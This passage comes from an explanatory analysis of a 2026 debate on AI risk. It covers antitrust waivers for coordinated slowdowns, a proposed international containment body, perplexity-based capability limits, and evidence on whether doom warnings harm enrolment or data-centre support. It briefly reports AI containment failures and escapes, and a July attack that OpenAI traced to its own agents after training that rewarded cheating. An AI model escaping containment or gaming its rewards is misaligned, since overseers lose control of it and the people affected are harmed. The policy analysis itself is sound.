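Labs could also escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together. Antitrust law makes this risky, because competitors who agree to hold back their products usually harm customers. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Altman wanted consistent federal safety rules but said labs did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

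Huang told Klein that requests like this were new to him. Dina reports that he described them as also covering product liability, but the request Huamani quotes concerns only antitrust law. The worry about antitrust is not new. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside the labs that safety work with competitors would attract regulators, and Anthropic had by then asked for official guidance. But some companies may have wanted more than Amodei requested in public. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

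On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make those chatbots. They argue that Amodei's essay and his rivals' public support for it on the same day amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They object to labs that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", which is close to what Huang told Klein five days later. They accept that a company can slow down by itself, and that companies can ask for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will presumably have to show that the executives agreed to do something, rather than merely endorsed the same idea.

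AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption has met resistance in Washington. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also suggest how labs could hold safety talks in the meantime.

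For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether cooperation on safety needs special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the authorities would help. The Justice Department, for example, can review a plan in advance and say whether it would challenge it. One expert said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another opposed an exemption but thought AI developers had shown that they lack the right incentives. This expert wanted rules that apply before harm occurs, which is nearly the opposite of Huang's position.

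A third expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that shows where the limit may lie. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Labs that share test methods or reports of escapes probably face much less legal risk than labs that agree to delay their models. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. So current law allows most of Huang's programme, but it is unclear whether it allows the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants.

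### An international body for containment

On 13 October, the day the Guardian published Hinton's reply to Huang, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to oversee containment. The body would set standards for testing AI models that can hack and keep a record of containment failures, according to Constantin. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the signatories want such models cut off from the internet by default. They also want breaches made public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

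Hinton, whom Huang accuses of ignoring science, signed a request for better sandboxes, which is close to the start of Huang's own programme. Unlike Huang's plan, the request would have outsiders set the standard and learn about failures. That would fill a gap in his plan, since customers, courts and auditors can't respond to an escape that a lab keeps secret.

It is less clear what the body could do to a lab that ignored it. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes a body that could enforce standards, whereas Constantin mentions only setting standards and recording failures. Governments, including those of the United States and China, would have to agree to enforcement. A public register of escapes would be much easier to set up and might be quite effective by itself, because insurers and customers could use it.

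### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed stopping earlier. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November Pachocki suggested limits for the whole industry. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman also called on labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Huang would check a finished system before its release, whereas this proposal would require a lab to show that its safeguards were good enough before it built a system beyond the limit. That would deal with Klein's objection that a system can do harm while still in testing.

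Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. If the model gave probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Labs usually quote its natural logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. The first limit would hold until labs' monitoring of AI behaviour had reached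 a specific milestone.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He pointed out that each lab tests its models on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. A lab with more repetitive code would get a lower loss from an equally capable model. He also argued that perplexity misses what models learn after this initial stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If labs agreed to limit only the initial stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path".

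His objection is serious, because OpenAI partly blames training that rewarded cheating for the July attack. But it applies to how the limit is measured, not to having one. Another weakness of OpenAI's proposal is that Altman and Brockman named nobody outside the companies to check that the companies were keeping to the limits. Kaplan's suggestion of placing outside evaluators inside the labs would help with this.

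### Where Huang and Hinton agree in practice

Huang and Hinton would give a lab much of the same advice:

| | Huang | Hinton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models under test | Isolate them | Isolate them, to an international standard |
| Effort on safety | Should rise from about 20% to about 80% | About a third of computing power |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors, as in finance | An international body that records failures |
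| Other countries | The US and China should cooperate on safety | Countries should cooperate, since none wants AI to take over |
| New laws | Existing ones are enough | Governments should regulate strongly |

Hinton's 2025 figure for effort covers research into safety, while Huang's covers every kind of checking, much of it for ordinary faults. Even so, Huang asks the labs for a bigger shift than Hinton does, though he calls Hinton irresponsible.

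They also agree that some AI systems should never leave the laboratory. In practice, they disagree about how to handle a lab that wrongly believes its systems are under control. Huang would let the lab decide, because he trusts its engineers and its fear of being sued. Hinton doubts that companies will do enough by themselves, and OpenAI's delay in tracing the July attack to its own agents supports that doubt.

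## Whether the warnings do harm, and who gains

Huang says that talk of AI doom discourages young people from going to college, turns communities against data centres and distracts from real problems. He also suspects that some of the people who spread it gain from the fear.

### Students

Scribner reports that Huang suggested fear for their job prospects is keeping many young people out of college. If this is true, enrolment should be lower than it would otherwise have been, and people who stayed away should give AI as a reason.

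Enrolment as a whole has not fallen. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) found 0.6 per cent more undergraduates in the United States in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. The large changes were between subjects:

| Change in enrolment, autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate programmes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
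| Computer and information science | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |
| Health | +6.2% | +4.3% | +2.0% |

*Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that enrolment growth did slow, from 2.4 per cent the year before. The figures cover about 46 per cent of institutions and will probably change when the final count appears in January. The number of 18-year-old undergraduates fell by 0.7 per cent, but American births fell by about 1.6 per cent between 2007 and 2008, so there were probably fewer 18-year-olds to enrol. People can also think less of college and still go. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) reports that total enrolment rose from 2022 to 2024 even though public opinion of college had worsened.

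Students who expect AI to write most code have a reason to study something like nursing instead, while those who expect everyone to be dead within ten years have less reason to study anything, especially on a long course. Doctoral enrolment fell by only 0.5 per cent and enrolment in health courses grew, so the figures fit fear for jobs much better than fear of extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

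Even that fear need not come from warnings, because students can see for themselves how hard it is for new programmers to find work. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, but also the cost of college and new limits on federal graduate loans. Tighter visa rules may explain part of the decline in graduate computing enrollment, since many graduate computing students come from abroad.

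If warnings did contribute, the likely cause is forecasts about jobs, such as Amodei's prediction that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. Hinton makes such forecasts too. But Klein had asked Huang about the chance of a catastrophe, and warnings about that are a poor explanation for students moving from computing to nursing. The move is harmful only if the job forecasts are wrong. If junior programming jobs really are disappearing, students benefited from hearing about it before choosing a degree.

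### Data centres

Dina reports that Huang told Klein alarmism was hurting the industry, including local support for data centres. Data centres do face opposition. *The data center boom and backlash* (Weitzman, 2026) describes states pausing new construction. *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash* (Waldman, 2026) reports that in August Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had spent years attracting data centres, stopped issuing permits for new ones until regulators could study their effects on the electric grid, water supplies and local communities.

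Researchers could test Huang's claim by showing an extinction warning to a randomly chosen half of a group, then asking everyone whether they would accept a data centre nearby. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The next best evidence is polls on why people oppose data centres, and these mostly point to electricity.

RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37 per cent of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support more than the next $45 did, which suggests that many people object to paying anything. Asked for their biggest concern, 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs, 24 per cent blackouts and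 21 per cent job losses. All other answers, including fear of AI itself, made up the remaining quarter or so.

The worry about bills may be mistaken. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, finds that data centres did not raise electricity bills through 2024 and lowered them in some places. A large new customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed cost of power lines with everyone else. He thinks the industry's deeper problems are that people don't trust it and that data centres provide few jobs.

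Garimella also reports that roughly 70 per cent of people in both parties oppose data centres, whether or not they live near one. This is the best evidence for Huang, because people who live far away can't be objecting to the noise. They may dislike AI or the companies that build it, and warnings could be part of the reason. Caulfield (2026), in *Note on Masley's "I think the data center backlash"*, mostly agrees with the blogger Andy Masley that people are objecting to data centres and not to AI. Caulfield thinks the issue has spread easily because almost anyone can attach a grievance to it, from lost farmland to the lack of cheap housing.

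Ford (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics*, comes closest to making Huang's connection. He argues that the AI industry advertised its products as harmful to ordinary people, who then acted accordingly. But he blames the companies' own sales talk, so his argument counts much more against the chief executives Huang criticised on CBS than against Hinton.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

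Huang has called fears of an existential threat a "distraction", without saying clearly from what. Presumably he means the engineering work he wants labs to do. Critics of the technology companies have long complained, similarly, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style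 of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen:

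| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would seem confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers applied a stricter test. The fall narrowly failed that test and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The rise of 0.18 was the only one of the six effects to pass. In every group, people remained more worried about present harms than about extinction.

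This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But the participants came from an online panel and read a few headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. The experiments also can't show how governments and companies divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, makes this point and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. If a regulator has 20 inspectors, assigning more of them to one danger leaves fewer for another, even if the public cares equally about both.

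*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument step by step, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry. Huang has argued that pessimism discourages investment rather than increasing it, and that this hurts the industry. The warnings could encourage some people to invest and deter others, but critics who say they contribute to the AI boom and those who say they hold it back can't both be right about the overall effect.

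Warnings of extinction may not move people very much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warning of extinction mobilises the public less effectively than warning of nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups, which have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. If they are right, Hinton's extinction warnings do less good than he hopes, but probably also less of the harm Huang describes.

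### Public opinion on the pace of AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that Americans want protection from both kinds of danger. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Only about half considered promoting innovation highly important.

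Huang might see this as the result of alarmism, but *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63 per cent already held the same view in February, months before the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown. The polls aren't fully comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, compared with almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75 per cent in February and 65 per cent in the later poll. Neither comparison suggests that the summer's warnings made the public more alarmed, although Hinton and others had been warning about AI for years before either poll.

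### The cost of false reassurance

If the danger is real, telling people not to worry can also do harm. In March 2009, small earthquakes were shaking L'Aquila, Italy, and a local technician was predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. Seismologists had good reason to reject his method, but a senior civil protection official went further and told the public that there was no danger. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives said some victims had stayed indoors because of what the official said, and a court convicted him of manslaughter.

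Huang makes a similar leap from the lack of evidence for a catastrophe to his 0 per cent for 2030. Dina notes that the labs, which publish risk estimates and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, do not put the risk at zero. Huang does ask the labs for a great deal of safety work, so he is not telling people to ignore the problem. But a government that believed his estimate of zero would have less reason to insist on the outside auditors he supports.

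*Nature* published an editorial in 2023 urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and a warning of a real danger prevents 100. The warning is worth giving if the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent. If people mostly ignore the warning, so that it prevents only 10 units of harm but frightens as many students, the chance has to be above about 9 per cent.

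False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings were false. No one can compile a similar record for extinction warnings, but people may stop listening to Hinton if his ten years pass without a catastrophe. This is a good reason for him to be more careful about dates.

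### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia has an enormous financial interest in how fast AI grows. In the quarter to October 2025, data centres brought in $51.2 billion of its $57.0 billion in revenue. *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) put the company's market value at roughly $5 trillion in June 2026. Huang owns more than 3 per cent of it, so his stake was worth over $150 billion. A long pause in AI development, or a widespread refusal to build data centres, would cost him a great deal.

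Nvidia also has interests in government policy. Boak reports that it fought the Biden administration's limits on selling chips to China, and that Huang thinks the United States has neglected energy production. Warnings make the limits easier to defend, because a government that thinks AI could be catastrophic has more reason to control who gets the chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent more than half an hour of an interview with Huang on whether to sell chips to China. In March, Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) covered China as well as Huang's irritation with "doomers" and their influence.

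Huang's interests are mixed. In June he told Boak that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards. His own remedy, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for evaluation, would also benefit Nvidia because it would require a lot of chips. He has suggested that alarm about AI brings business to the cybersecurity industry, but Nvidia launched its own product for containing AI agents five days after the Klein episode.

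### What the labs and Hinton stand to gain

Huang's suspicion that the labs want relief from existing law, which Hong reports, has some basis, because Amodei did ask for an antitrust waiver.

Strict rules could also protect the largest labs. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, the tests would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion a year, but half at one earning $100 million. Altman's change of mind also invites suspicion, because he earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies.

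But the labs would also lose customers in a slowdown, and Amodei's proposals include independent evaluators who would check his own company. Boak reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may each be worth more than $1 trillion once they go public. Investors might take frightening talk as a sign that the technology is powerful, or that governments will restrict it. One can easily construct a selfish motive for almost anything an AI company says, so such explanations are hard to disprove.

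Hinton has less to gain. He left Google so that he could speak freely, and said at the time that the company had acted very responsibly. But he does have some personal stake. He was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, although a general slowdown in AI development would probably hurt that investment. His warnings also bring him attention and invitations to speak, and retracting them would embarrass him. Still, he has admitted mistakes before, including his prediction about radiologists.

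### What a motive can show

A motive affects how much we should learn from someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and an expert with nothing at stake tells you it is safe. This expert would say so 90 per cent of the time if AI were safe, but only 20 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. Your estimate should then fall to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 2.4\%$$

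Suppose the speaker runs a chip company and would call AI safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't. The same assurance should then lower your estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent. If he would say it whatever the facts, your estimate should stay at 10 per cent and not rise, because a motive to say that AI is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. These percentages are invented. The same reasoning applies to a lab that might exaggerate the danger.

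Someone can also profit from a warning that is true. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, resisted regulation for years and then supported international limits in 1986. Critics noticed that it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for a claim. They are a reason to ask for independent tests of Nvidia's claim that its new platform could have stopped the Hugging Face attack, or of a lab's claim that its sandboxes are secure. They matter much less for arguments that anyone can check, such as Hinton's claim that control is useful for almost any goal, or Huang's point that nobody has measured the chance of catastrophe. Zvi accuses Huang of "talking his book", or promoting his own investments, when Huang discusses Nvidia's business, but still answers his technical claims one by one.

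People are more believable when they say something that could hurt their own interests. The frontier labs are among Nvidia's most important customers, so Huang had little commercial reason to say that the ones that can't contain their experiments should close.
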